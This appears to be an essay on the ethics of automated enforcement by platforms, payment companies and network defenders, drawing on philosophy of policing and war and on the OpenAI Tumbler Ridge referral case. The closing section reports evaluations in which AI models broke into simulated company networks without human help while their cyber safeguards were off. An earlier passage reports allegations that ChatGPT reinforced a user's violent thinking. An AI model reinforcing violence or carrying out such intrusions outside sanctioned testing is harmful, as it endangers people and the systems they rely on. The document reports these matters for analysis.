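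They admit that the evidence on large-scale harm from social media, for example to democracy or teenagers' mental health, is disputed. Their argument about arbitrariness needs much less evidence. If a platform deletes one woman's post and promotes another woman's post that says the same thing, it has treated the first woman unfairly, even if social media does not harm democracy.

Software complicates this test, which Kashyap and Formosa do not apply to scores. An enforcement system is consistent in one sense, because it treats all posts with the same score the same way. But two posts that mean the same thing can get different scores because one is in an unusual dialect. Whoever wrote that post has the same complaint as before, and applying the threshold consistently does not answer it. A payment company that tightens its settings during a wave of fraud is in a better position, because it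 has a reason for treating Monday's payment differently from Tuesday's.

Consistent enforcement is not enough either. Facebook used to remove photographs of women breastfeeding under its nudity rule. Kashyap and Formosa accept that such removals could be consistent and still wrong because the rule itself was unjust, so they classify them as harm.

Defenders of ownership can reasonably reply that a hostess who invites people to discuss politics may turn away a random half of her brown-haired guests. They may feel insulted, but it is her house and they can go to another party. Kashyap and Formosa answer that a large platform is not like a private party, because it hosts part of the public debate, newspapers and political movements depend on it, and a user who leaves can't take her audience with her. This seems right for Facebook, but it is much less convincing for a forum of 300 people who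 restore clocks, where the ownership argument may be good enough.

The argument from ownership fits payment companies and banks less well, although Kashyap and Formosa write only about social media. A payment company that declines to carry a payment is like the hostess who declines to admit a guest. But if it also withholds the customer's balance, owning the service doesn't entitle it to the customer's money. It needs a further justification, such as evidence that somebody stole the money. Leaving a bank is a remedy only if another bank will open an account for the customer.

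A contract might give a company the authority that ownership does not, since users agree to the terms when they sign up. But a contract would bind the company too. Kashyap and Formosa describe the formal terms as mainly a protection against lawsuits, while users look to the published community guidelines to find out what they may say. Publishing those guidelines leads people to expect that the company will leave them alone if they comply. Yet González Mama and colleagues note that companies can change the rules on their own and often leave them vague. Agreeing to rules that the company can rewrite at any time is weak consent, especially for users who cannot easily leave.

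### The duty to avoid complicity

Ownership gives a company permission to moderate its platform, but doesn't explain why it would ever have to. Howard thinks companies often do have a duty to moderate, because a platform that does nothing can become complicit in what its users do. He compares it to a car park whose owner refuses to install lights although people keep getting robbed there. The robbers are the main wrongdoers, but the owner is partly responsible because he provided the space, could foresee the robberies, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent them.

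This duty is stronger than the duty to rescue. A passer-by must pull a drowning child out of a pond but need not hire lifeguards. Someone who carelessly sends a boulder rolling towards another person must do much more to save him than a passer-by would. Howard thinks platforms are close enough to that position to have to search for dangerous speech. They have to do still more about speech that their own algorithms promote, because promoting it adds to the harm, much as a gun dealer who sells a terrorist a bigger gun contributes to more deaths.

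Howard limits the duty to reasonable steps, because a car park could rule out robberies only by closing, and then nobody could park there. Howard also counts burdens on the public as well as on the company. Those burdens include wrongful removals, so a platform can't use its fear of complicity to justify whatever threshold it likes.

Complicity is a better justification than ownership for the acts in the invented cases, because it concerns the people the system protects. A payment company that knowingly let thieves use its network would also be contributing to theft, though Howard does not discuss payments. But a duty to prevent wrongdoing does not confer the right to make the final decision about who did wrong. The car park's owner should install lights and may have to turn away a man who keeps breaking windows. If the man says the guards have confused him with his brother, the owner's duty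 does not make the owner the right person to settle the dispute.

Some people think platforms should not remove such speech. The philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that the big platforms have become public forums, so they must be as neutral between opinions as a state. Howard replies that Facebook would then have to allow pornography and spam, and hardly anyone believes it must. He adds that many people oppose state bans on hate speech mainly because they fear what a state might do with the power, whereas a platform cannot imprison anyone. But he accepts that platforms should explain themselves publicly and avoid excessively burdening the speech of racial minorities.

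### Can companies use tests written for states?

A legislature could give a company clearer authority by telling it what to do. The law would then bind both the company and its users, as it binds police officers and suspects. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes some way towards this. Article 14, for example, requires companies to take account of users' fundamental rights when they apply their own terms.

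González Mama and colleagues warn that a state can restrict speech through platforms without passing the test set by human rights law. Under that test, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of a short list of legitimate aims, and be necessary and proportionate. A state bypasses this test if a statute orders platforms to reduce vaguely defined "systemic risks" and they respond by deleting lawful posts. Platforms have an incentive to delete too much because they face penalties for leaving harmful posts up.

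One proposed solution, urged by United Nations experts and Meta's Oversight Board, is to make the platforms themselves pass the test. González Mama and colleagues object that the test presupposes institutions that companies don't have. "Law" here means rules made publicly through a democratic process, not terms of service that a company drafts for itself. The legitimate aims are public ones, such as protecting other people's rights, while a company may ban nudity simply because advertisers dislike it. In 2025 even the Colombian Constitutional Court acknowledged that the requirement of legality is hard to apply to platforms. The worst outcome would be for a company to cite the test to make its decisions look respectable while nobody checks how the company applied it.

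Supporters of the Digital Services Act defend it by replying that states can bind companies by statute, and that their duty to protect human rights may require them to. González Mama and colleagues accept this, but they say it does not settle how to adapt for companies a test designed to restrain governments.

Their objection is convincing about law and legitimate aims, but weaker against necessity and proportionality, which do not depend on constitutions. Private individuals must meet both requirements when they defend themselves. A shop can likewise ask whether a challenge would stop the attack as well as a block would, and whether 399 students should lose access because of one laptop. The shop has nobody else to check its answers, which is a good reason to add outside review but hardly justifies dropping the two requirements.

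### What an operator owes afterwards

Under the policing model, much of the protection comes after the act. If an AI system enforced the rules, the people affected would receive reasons and could appeal to a human, and mistakes would be corrected and their causes investigated.

The reasons have to be specific enough to answer. If the platform tells the woman with the bruised arm only that she broke its rules, she has nothing to argue with. If it says that its software classified her photograph as graphic violence, she can reply that it shows a bruise and that she posted it to a support group. Fraud is harder, because a full explanation could teach thieves which signals to avoid. A payment company could still tell the man with the van that it stopped the payment as possible fraud, and explain how to prove he is the cardholder, without listing the signals.

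A human should hear the appeal because the software will usually repeat its mistake. If it classifies a bruise as violence, it will do so again on appeal unless someone has given it new information. The reviewer also needs the power to overrule the software's score and enough time to look at the evidence, or the review will do little except add a delay.

To correct the mistake, the platform should restore the photograph, cancel the strike, lift any suspension that depended on it, and look for other people affected by the same error. Software errors tend to occur in clusters, so if a faulty update removed her photograph, it probably removed thousands of others, and most of their owners will never complain. Similarly, a police force that found a broken breathalyser would have to review the case of every driver tested with it, including those who never contested the result.

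Kashyap and Formosa argue that companies should let users appeal and should answer them within a reasonable time. Like Douek, they accept that mistakes are unavoidable at such a scale. They think fines may be unreasonable for a company that acts openly and in good faith, which includes handling appeals this way. They consider the cost justified, even if users bear some of it.

### A court for a platform

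When a company hears appeals in-house, it judges its own decisions. Meta has gone further than most by setting up its Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021. Gowder (2023) offers a qualified defence of the Board in *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*. Meta had put almost $300 million into a trust to fund the Board, giving its members some independence. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual cases but can reject its policy advice.

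The Oversight Board's best-known early case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended after the attack on the US Congress in January 2021. The Board received almost 10,000 public comments. It upheld the suspension but told Facebook that it could not leave it indefinite and had to reconsider it formally. A court reviewing an emergency police measure might well have ruled similarly, accepting the measure but asking when it would end.

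Gowder agrees with Douek that the Board has too many cases to give each user anything like due process, so it mostly serves as a check on the general shape of the rules. If it took many more cases, it would have to hand decisions to staff, who might gain too much influence, or to small panels that might contradict one another. Gowder suggests putting panels of ordinary users from each country between the moderators and the Board. These panels would know more about local circumstances and could filter out hopeless appeals.

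Such panels would work well for the woman with the bruise, since ordinary users can probably tell a support group from a page that glorifies violence. They would work less well in the van case, because a fraud appeal depends on private financial records that the customer may not want strangers to read.

The Board is also a weaker common judge than a court because its power comes from its agreement with Meta. Gowder doubts that lawsuits, politics or the loss of users would do Meta much harm if it disobeyed the Board. The Board should be most effective in cases that get the most public attention, such as a former president's, but a wronged user needs it least in those cases.

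### What appeals can and cannot measure

The Digital Services Act covers far more people and lets them contest a platform's restrictions. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, which shows that contesting them does some good. The European database contains 3.8 billion decisions from a 180-day period. At that pace, platforms would have made about 15 billion decisions in those two years and reversed roughly 0.3% of them. The comparison is rough, because the pace varies and the two figures may not cover quite the same decisions.

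A reversal rate of 0.3% probably understates how often platforms are wrong, because they reverse a decision only if something, usually a complaint, prompts them to review it. Meta's own sampling suggests that up to one in ten Facebook removals is wrong.

The share of appeals that succeed can mislead in the opposite direction, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wronged users appeal, and so do 5% of the others. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the figures are as follows. The right-hand column shows the figures if the platform hides the appeal form so that only a fifth as many people find it.

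| | Form easy to find | Form hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals by wronged users | 50 | 10 |
| Appeals by other users | 45 | 9 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 53% |
| Share of all removals reversed | 5% | 1% |

The true error rate is 10% throughout, and neither measure shows it. Hiding the appeal form also makes the platform look better, because it then reverses only 1% of its removals. To find the error rate, the platform would have to review a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed. Ideally, an outside body would draw the sample, since the company has an interest in the result.

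Appeals are still essential for the people who make them, and they can reveal a fault that the company did not know to look for. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, could have learned a great deal from its appeals, only 8% of which upheld its findings of fraud.

### When should a company call the police?

All these remedies are for people a company has acted against. A company can also do too little, if it bans someone the police ought to know about without telling them.

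In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for activity connected with violence. Human reviewers examined it and the company banned the user. O'Leary (2026), a letter from an OpenAI vice president to a Canadian minister, says that reviewers also considered referring the case to the police but did not find "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the user's mother and half-brother, five pupils at a local school and an education assistant. The user then died by suicide. OpenAI found the user's second account only after the user's name became public.

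OpenAI admits the ban and the decision not to call the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting them. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that other suits blame the company's global affairs team. OpenAI denies those claims. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, stresses that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who made the decision or whether a report would have prevented the killings.

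OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that a referral to the police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". This is close to the standard that police officers must meet before they shoot somebody, and it looks too strict for calling the police. Officers can start asking questions on much weaker evidence, and they can find out things that a company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun. If the company waits for signs of imminent violence, it has to judge how dangerous the person is, which the police are better equipped to investigate.

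A ban was also the wrong measure for this danger. Closing a thief's account at a payment company stops him from using it to steal, but a violent person who loses his ChatGPT account is still free to hurt people. The ban may deny him some help, but the company can no longer see what he is planning. If a threat will continue outside the service, the company has a strong reason to refer the case to someone who can avert it.

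OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible", but allows a referral even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary says the company would report the 2025 account under the new rules. This claim calls for a little caution, because a company that knows how a case ended can easily say it would now decide differently. The dissenting judges in the Gibraltar case gave a similar warning about hindsight.

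A lower threshold will also expose more harmless people to the police. Novelists use ChatGPT to plot fictional murders, and frightened people describe violence they fear from others. Suppose OpenAI flagged 10,000 such users and one in 1,000 was dangerous. Reporting them all would alert the police to 10 dangerous people and 9,990 harmless ones, some of whom might find armed officers at the door. Human reviewers should first remove most of the harmless cases, and the company should send the police only the conversations relevant to the danger.

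Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. To judge whether it is far too high or far too low, one would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and how often the police found a real danger. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

Reporting some crimes takes less guesswork. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026, covering about as many pieces of content. A reviewer can often recognise an image of child abuse by looking at it. Reporting someone who might become violent requires a prediction, so such reports are probably far rarer and more often mistaken.

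The courts now have to decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company. 정 adds that OpenAI may have had a legal duty even if the case fell short of its own threshold, because a company cannot set the limits of its own legal duties. He also warns that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may take on more responsibility than one that never looks, which could encourage companies not to look.

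Howard's account of complicity removes the moral side of this paradox, because it holds a company responsible for what it should have foreseen, even if it chose not to look. He does not discuss chatbots in this much detail, and he does not discuss the shooting. The lawsuits also allege that ChatGPT accepted and reinforced the user's violent thinking. If that is true, OpenAI was less like the passer-by at the pond than the person who set the boulder rolling, and it had to do more to protect the victims.

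Legislators could remove much of the uncertainty by setting the reporting threshold themselves. 정 describes how a company in South Korea could face a negligence claim if it stayed silent and a privacy complaint if it reported a user. A statute that specified when to report, and protected companies that complied, would spare them that choice. It would also let the public debate the threshold, which OpenAI has so far set with experts it chose.

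The case for referring someone to the police depends on what happens next. If courts supervise the police, a report puts the dispute before a judge with authority over both sides. But in a country where the police answer to nobody, a report may get a dissident imprisoned for a joke about the president, so a company should demand far stronger evidence before reporting anyone there, if it does so at all.

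Even where the courts are good, a person has to know he has been reported before he can contest the report. OpenAI lets people appeal bans, but its account of the process does not mention telling users that it has reported them. It makes sense not to tell them while officers are investigating, since a warning could put somebody in danger. Once officers have concluded that the novelist was only writing fiction, there seems to be little reason not to tell him about the report.

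## Why soldiers may do more than police, and whether software can claim the same

The officers who question the novelist need grounds for suspecting him in particular, and they may not harm him just for belonging to a group. A soldier may kill a sleeping enemy for that reason alone. If both rules are right, something must explain the difference. An operator can claim a soldier's wider permissions only if that explanation also applies to its software.

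### Does war have a morality of its own?

Some philosophers think the moral difference between what soldiers and police may do is smaller than the legal one. Revisionists such as McMahan hold that war has no morality of its own, so killing in war is permissible only if it would be permissible in peacetime in the same circumstances. As Miller describes the method, McMahan starts with one person defending himself and works up to many people attacking and defending one another over a long period. On this account, nobody gains an extra permission just because the fighting has become a war.

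Critics object that this would forbid nearly all wars. Lazar calls the problem the responsibility dilemma. Suppose 300 of an invading army's 1,000 soldiers knew the invasion was unjust and joined anyway, while the other 700 are frightened conscripts or believed their government's lies. If it takes a lot of responsibility to make someone liable to be killed, only the 300 are liable. This leads towards pacifism, because defenders who can't tell the soldiers apart will kill about seven people who are not liable for every three who are. If a little responsibility is enough, the 700 are liable too, but so are the voters and taxpayers who made McMahan's test look too broad, and this leads towards total war.

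Revisionists can reply that few wars are justified, which is not absurd given the history of war. They can also say that defenders may kill some people who are not liable to be killed if this prevents far more wrongful deaths. Finally, they can separate morality from law, as McMahan does when he accepts that there are moral reasons for the law of war to differ from the morality of killing.

Walzer takes the opposite view, that war is a relation between political communities and soldiers act as their communities' instruments. Revisionists answer that a community's cause can justify killing only if it protects individual people, because being organised doesn't by itself give any group, such as a gang, the right to kill.

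An operator gains little from this debate about armies, whichever side is right. If the revisionists are right, there is no separate morality of war for a company to adopt, and it must show that its own circumstances justify what it does. If Walzer is right, war has special rules because political communities fight it, and a payment company isn't a political community. The critics object that strict standards in war might force a country to surrender to an invader, but a company can't make the same objection, because a platform that kept to strict standards would only have to put up with more spam.

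### One morality in different circumstances

Gastineau explains the gap between soldiers and police without giving war a morality of its own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The same conditions govern all defensive force, including liability, necessity and proportionality.
2. What they permit depends on the threat, on the milder means available and on what the defender can know.
3. Soldiers usually face graver threats than police officers do, have fewer milder means and know less.
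4. The same conditions therefore usually permit soldiers to do more.

The word "usually" limits the conclusion. A soldier at a checkpoint in a quiet town, with handcuffs, a radio and a prison nearby, is in much the same position as a police officer, so on this account he has no more right to kill than the officer.

The first two differences are straightforward. Arresting a lone robber generally ends the danger he poses, but a fighter who slips away tonight may attack again tomorrow, and if he is caught, his unit will carry on without him. Police can surround a house and wait, while a patrol behind enemy lines may have no way to hold a prisoner.

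The third is more puzzling, because ignorance is normally a reason to hold fire. In *Towards a Moral Division of Labour between IHL and IHRL*, a chapter comparing the law of war with human rights law, Dill argues that beyond a certain level of doubt a person may not kill a possible attacker, even in self-defence.

Some invented figures show how the three differences interact. Suppose an armed stranger is an attacker with probability p, and that an attacker left alone would kill k people on average. Ignore the attacker's own life, and count killing an innocent person as twice as bad as failing to save one. A defender may then shoot if

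p × k > 2(1 − p)

On a city street, k might be 0.5, because many robbers never fire and other officers can cut off the escape, so the officer would need p to be above 0.8. If the stranger seems to be setting up a mortar outside a village and nobody can get close enough to stop him, k might be 4, and p would only need to be above about 0.33.

A soldier may act on weaker evidence than a police officer because he faces a greater threat and has no milder way to stop it. Being less sure lowers p and so makes the shot harder to justify. At a probability of 0.08, the accuracy of the fraud flags in the ten-million-payment example, k would have to exceed 23. Uncertainty therefore helps justify the shot only indirectly, when the soldier can't safely wait to find out more.

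For an enforcement system, the same three differences become questions about the operator's circumstances. One is whether the threat is organised and sustained, as it is when a ring of scammers replaces every account the platform closes. Even a short attack might qualify. To decide whether fighting inside a country amounts to an armed conflict, courts consider factors such as how often the sides clash, how many people take part and how much they destroy. Dill mentions a case from Argentina in which one brief but intense attack was enough. A flood of stolen card numbers over a single weekend could be a comparable attack on a business.

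The ring is organised, but the platform still has to connect each account to it. A wave of fraud makes any odd payment more likely to be fraudulent, but it doesn't make the man with the broken van a member of the ring.

Operators have a much weaker case for claiming that milder means are out of reach. Dill's discussion of control helps explain why. She argues that if a state's forces can quickly subdue an opponent, their use of force shows that they are in control, but if the fighting drags on, neither side is. By this measure, a platform has complete control over each account, since it can lock or close any of them in a second, but very little control over the person behind the account, who can open another one from a different phone.

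The platform controls the account, so it can use milder measures, such as delaying a message, capping the number of messages or asking for proof of identity. The scammer's ability to come back is a reason to check new accounts better, but a much weaker reason to treat each suspected account more harshly, because the scammer will replace a deleted account as easily as a locked one.

How well the system can tell attackers from other people depends partly on how much checking its operator does. A bank that is unsure about a transfer can hold it for an hour and call the customer, but the soldier can't ask the mortar crew to confirm who they are. Uncertainty doesn't give an operator wider permission to act if the operator could easily resolve it and chooses not to.

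### Duties that come with the job

Miller thinks individual self-defence cannot explain everything soldiers and police may do. He objects that McMahan lacks an account of how people act together in organisations, which is how states fight wars. For example, a mortar squad destroys enemy guns so that infantry can advance under air cover. The man loading the mortar may be in no danger, and we can't understand what he is doing without knowing how his task contributes to defeating the enemy.

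Miller begins with individuals, who have a right to defend themselves and a duty to help others in danger if they can do so without risking their own lives. But individuals acting alone cannot protect a whole community. Once enough people need protection, the community has a joint duty to set up institutions that provide it.

Those institutions then give their members new rights and duties, some of which nobody had before. A police officer has to go out and arrest armed criminals anywhere in the jurisdiction, which no passer-by ever had to do. The duty comes with the job, so an Australian officer does not have it in China.

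On Miller's account, a soldier may do more than a police officer, even when the two face similar dangers, because their jobs have different purposes. Police exist to uphold the law, mainly by arresting people, while armies exist to defend a state against armed attack, mainly with lethal force.

A role can also permit police to do things that self-defence would not. Miller argues that officers may sometimes kill a fleeing suspect in a serious crime if they cannot otherwise prevent the escape, even if the suspect threatens only those trying to make the arrest. Ford, in *Restraining Police Use of Lethal Force and the Moral Problem of Militarization*, also denies that self-defence is the basis for police use of force. Because the state has a monopoly on force, its officers have permissions that ordinary people lack, but they also have a duty to go to greater lengths to avoid killing. An operator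 that wants these permissions would have to accept that duty too.

In Miller's theory of self-defence, the defender's role matters especially when he is protecting someone else. Miller thinks a culpable attacker suspends his right not to be killed by his victim, but not automatically his right not to be killed by a third person. The third person may still be justified in killing him, but needs a separate reason. Miller does not extend this to lesser harms. If the theory did cover them, a thief using a stolen card would lose some protection against the cardholder but not against the payment company. The company would need its own justification, perhaps its duty to protect its customers.

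A weakness of Miller's theory is that an attacker can suspend his right to life even when nobody needs to kill him. In a review of Miller, the philosopher David Killoren imagines a scrawny philosopher attacking a professional boxer, who could walk away. Miller agrees that the boxer should normally spare him, for example out of mercy or for the sake of his family. Killoren replies that killing the attacker unnecessarily would also wrong the attacker himself. This seems right. Similarly, if a platform permanently bans a spammer when a one-day lock would have stopped him, the spammer has a complaint of his own, even though he broke the rules.

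In Miller's account, a role gets its authority from a collective good, so a company's role could give it something like a soldier's permissions only if it serves such a good. People produce a collective good by working together in institutions, it is available to the whole community, and the community's members have a joint right to it. Protecting people from fraud might qualify, at least where everyone depends on the payment network, but protecting one shop's revenue does not.

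Miller also insists that an account of an institution's purpose must fit what the institution does. If the Australian Defence Force never trained for or fought a war of national defence, it would be hard to argue that its purpose was national defence. By the same standard, a company can't easily describe its fraud team as guardians of the public if it judges the team only by how much money it saves merchants.

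Even a team that protects the public has a job closer to a security guard's than a soldier's, because it looks after a service's users in a society that already has police and courts. Legislators could create a stronger role. Miller accepts that new security needs can justify new institutions, and gives national cyberwarfare forces as a possible example. But a company cannot acquire such a role by deciding it is at war with fraudsters.

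### Rules for frightened people

Dill offers a different justification for the law of war, based on how soldiers will respond to it. She thinks the law has two moral tasks, to guide people towards doing what is right and to protect people's rights as fully as possible in practice. One rule usually serves both, because the best way to prevent wrongs is normally to tell people not to commit them. But one rule cannot serve both when people will not follow the rule that tells them to do what is right, or when trying to follow it leads them to do more harm.

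Dill shares the revisionists' view that people lose their right to life only through their own responsible conduct. By that standard, human rights law at first seems better than the law of war. The law of war permits attacks on people because of their status, even if they are army cooks, and gives both sides the same permissions. It also requires less certainty that civilian deaths are unavoidable than human rights law does.

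Dill argues that the confusion of battle does not by itself reverse this judgement, even though a soldier may have to guess the intentions of dozens of people at long range. Under human rights law, the default in cases of doubt is not to kill, which is typically the right answer. Human rights law therefore remains the better guide to conduct even in protracted fighting, provided that soldiers on both sides apply it as if their own cause were lawful.

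Human rights law does worse at the second task. A soldier who keeps holding fire is more likely to lose the battle, and one who stops to check whether a stranger is dangerous is more likely to die. Superiors and courts can seldom see enough of the fighting to punish disobedience. Exhaustion and the deaths of comrades also make everyone on the other side look threatening. Under human rights law, whether a soldier may shoot someone depends on what that person is doing, so a terrified soldier may persuade himself that a civilian is a threat. A rule that forbids attacks on civilians and allows them on enemy soldiers leaves him less to judge.

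Hypothetical numbers, which are not Dill's, make the effect easier to see. Suppose soldiers commit 100 wrongful killings a month if they all ignore the law, 10 if they all obey a strict rule, and 40 if they all obey a looser one. Suppose also that killings fall in proportion to the share of soldiers who obey.

| Rule | Share who obey | Wrongful killings a month |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 46 |
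| Strict | 50% | 55 |
| Strict | 60% | 46 |
| Strict | 100% | 10 |

The strict rule results in less wrongful killing only if more than 60% of the soldiers obey it. If fewer do, the more permissive law prevents more of these deaths.

Dill concludes that the law of war should govern protracted fighting and that human rights law should govern everything less intense. She does not think the law of war is ideal even for protracted fighting, and suggests that soldiers might obey a somewhat stricter version. She accepts concessions to soldiers' weakness only if they leave people better protected than they would be without any law. Otherwise, she thinks the law should state what is right and risk being ignored.

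She thinks crossing a border makes no difference by itself. Fighting abroad can make it harder to know the enemy, but good intelligence matters more than location.

Her argument gives enforcement systems very little support. Software applies whatever threshold its operator sets, however strict, so a strict rule in the software corresponds to the last row of the table. The weak point is the company that chooses the threshold, which may fear fraud losses, bad headlines or fines for leaving harmful posts up. This fear is probably the closest equivalent to a soldier's, and it can certainly lead a company to block too much.

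However, Dill's case for looser rules depends on failings that the law cannot correct. Nobody can rerun a battle to see whether a soldier needed to fire, but a regulator could demand a company's records, have reviewers check a random sample of its blocks and fine it for setting a reckless threshold. Regulators should therefore supervise a fearful operator, because a looser rule would only let it act on its fear.

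The war model would not make the software's task much simpler either. Dill's clear distinction between soldiers and civilians is easiest to apply when soldiers wear uniforms. Scammers try to look like customers, so deciding that an account belongs to a scam ring takes the same sort of judgement as deciding that a payment is fraudulent.

A company that adopted the whole war model would also have to give its enemies equal permissions, which would allow fraudsters to fight back. Operators who talk of a war on fraud presumably don't intend this. Soldiers on both sides have equal permissions because they often cannot tell whether their cause is just, and because few would obey a law that allowed only the other side to fight. Neither reason applies to a thief who knows that the card he is using is stolen.

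### Does a machine lose the right to defend itself?

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a military robot need not put its own survival first. It could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and a commander could sacrifice it if necessary.

If so, the case for applying the law of war is weaker for robots, although Dill does not discuss this. A robot has no life to lose and no dead friends to avenge. Of the pressures that make soldiers disobey strict rules, only the wish to win would remain, and it would be the commanders' wish. So it seems an army should hold its robots to stricter rules than its soldiers.

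A more direct argument for strictness is that a robot has no right of self-defense, which is part of what permits a soldier to shoot. Whoever sends the robot must therefore justify its shots by the danger to other people.

The effect of removing the officer's own risk depends on how much danger other people are in. In the city street example, an attacker left alone would kill 0.5 people on average. Suppose that 0.4 of this is the risk to the officer and 0.1 is the risk to everyone else. The officer may shoot if the chance that the stranger is an attacker exceeds 0.8. If a robot takes the officer's place, the expected deaths fall to 0.1 and the chance must exceed about 0.95. But if the stranger also threatens a crowded school, so that the expected deaths among others are 4, replacing the officer raises the required chance only from about 0.31 to 0.33.

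So the machine has no life to lose, which matters a great deal when it would mainly be protecting itself, but hardly at all when it is protecting a school. It may still use force to defend other people, but it doesn't have the extra permission that an officer gets from being in danger.

A killing can be justified even if the killer faces no risk. A police sniper on a roof may be safe when he shoots a man who is about to kill a hostage, and few people would think the shot more justified if the man could shoot back. Some people still think that killing without risk is wrong in itself, at least in war. *Asymmetric Killing*, a web page from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, describes a book about whether violence can become so one-sided that it loses its moral basis. The book compares American drone campaigns with sniping and with bombing from manned aircraft.

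It may be misleading to say the machine has permissions at all. Miller considers people indirectly responsible for killing by autonomous drones, since they program the drones and switch them on. On that view the permission belongs to those people, and they can't acquire a right of self-defence by putting a machine in danger on their behalf.

In *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016), Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued for a complete ban on weapons without meaningful human control in police work. Police have a duty to protect the public, and human rights standards require more personal judgement about the use of force than the laws of war do. He was particularly concerned about life, bodily integrity and dignity.

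A frozen payment rarely threatens any of these as directly, so his ban does not extend to fraud software, but another of his points seems to apply. He argued that a machine under human control can give people more control over the use of force, and that they should therefore meet a higher standard. Staff who set a fraud threshold can test it on old cases for weeks before it affects anyone, so they have less excuse for a mistake than an officer facing a man with a knife, who has no such opportunity.

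Enforcement systems seldom protect themselves, but the shop's filter might have to if an attacker flooded it with requests to make it crash. The filter's own survival has no moral weight, so a block has to be justified by the harm the shop and its customers would suffer while the filter is down. If a spare filter takes over within ten seconds and the interruption costs $20, the shop can't justify a day-long block that costs innocent subscribers $1,200. It may well be able to justify that block if the crash would expose thousands of customers' passwords.

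The shop's own money matters too, because it belongs to people. But a company can't turn lost revenue into a threat to life by calling it a fight for survival. If fraud really would bankrupt the company, we should weigh the harm to its staff and customers.

Because a machine feels no fear, its operator also has more time to check, but only if the people the machine protects can wait. A bank can often hold a suspicious transfer overnight, but when a stalking victim's address is already online, a delay that long leaves the victim in danger.

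## Network defence against attackers abroad

Hospitals and power companies can have as little time to act as the stalking victim, and their attackers are often harder to stop. A hacking group may work in shifts for a foreign intelligence service, replace every server it loses and live in a country that will never extradite its members. This is the strongest case for the war model, because such a group is organised and persistent enough to meet the first test for wartime permissions and, in Locke's terms, it and its victims have no common judge.

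Even if these attackers are enemies, their victims still have to decide what to do about the machines the attack comes from, many of which belong to somebody else.

### From blocking to breaking in

The mildest measure is to block traffic at the edge of the defender's network, as a firewall does. The defender can also divert an intruder to a honeypot, a decoy file or server that honest users have no reason to open. The intruder wastes time on it and reveals something about how he works.

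A bolder kind of diversion is to take over an address that the attackers use. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for the internet address of a server that had controlled a version of PlugX, a spying program that the US Justice Department links to hackers paid by the Chinese government. Infected computers kept contacting the address for instructions, so Sekoia could count them. On a typical day, requests came from 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses. Sekoia could also have told the program to delete itself, but it left that decision to national authorities because the command would have changed other people's computers.

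Defence of one's own network ends, and active defence begins, at the point where Sekoia stopped. The measures also differ in how much the defender has to know before using them:

| Measure | Where it takes effect | What the defender has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Block or slow down traffic | The defender's network | The traffic is harmful |
| Divert an intruder to a decoy | The defender's network | The visitor has no business there |
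| Take over an address the attackers use | A server the defender now controls | Infected machines depend on that address |
| Enter a machine to look around | Somebody else's machine | Whose machine it is, and in which country |
| Delete files or disable the machine | Somebody else's machine | Also what else the machine does, and whether disabling it will stop the attack |

International law makes a similar distinction for states. Haataja (2024) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, that a state may let software block hostile traffic from abroad without human approval, because the block has no effect in any other country. Disabling a computer abroad can break the law even if the state calls it defence, because legality depends mainly on the effect.

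Governments disagree about how large an effect a cyber operation must have to violate another state's sovereignty. France and Iran appear to hold that any unauthorised entry into their systems does, while New Zealand thinks some intrusions do not. Britain does not treat sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, though it accepts that other rules, such as the ban on using force, still apply.

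### How fast are the attackers?

The usual argument for letting software go further is speed. Margulies (2020) writes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* that a few seconds can separate an effective response from devastating damage, and that machines should act in that time.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced AI models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break all the way into the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

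The institute then worked with a security firm for five months to build a much harder network, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, although nobody had deliberately built in a vulnerability. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

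The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

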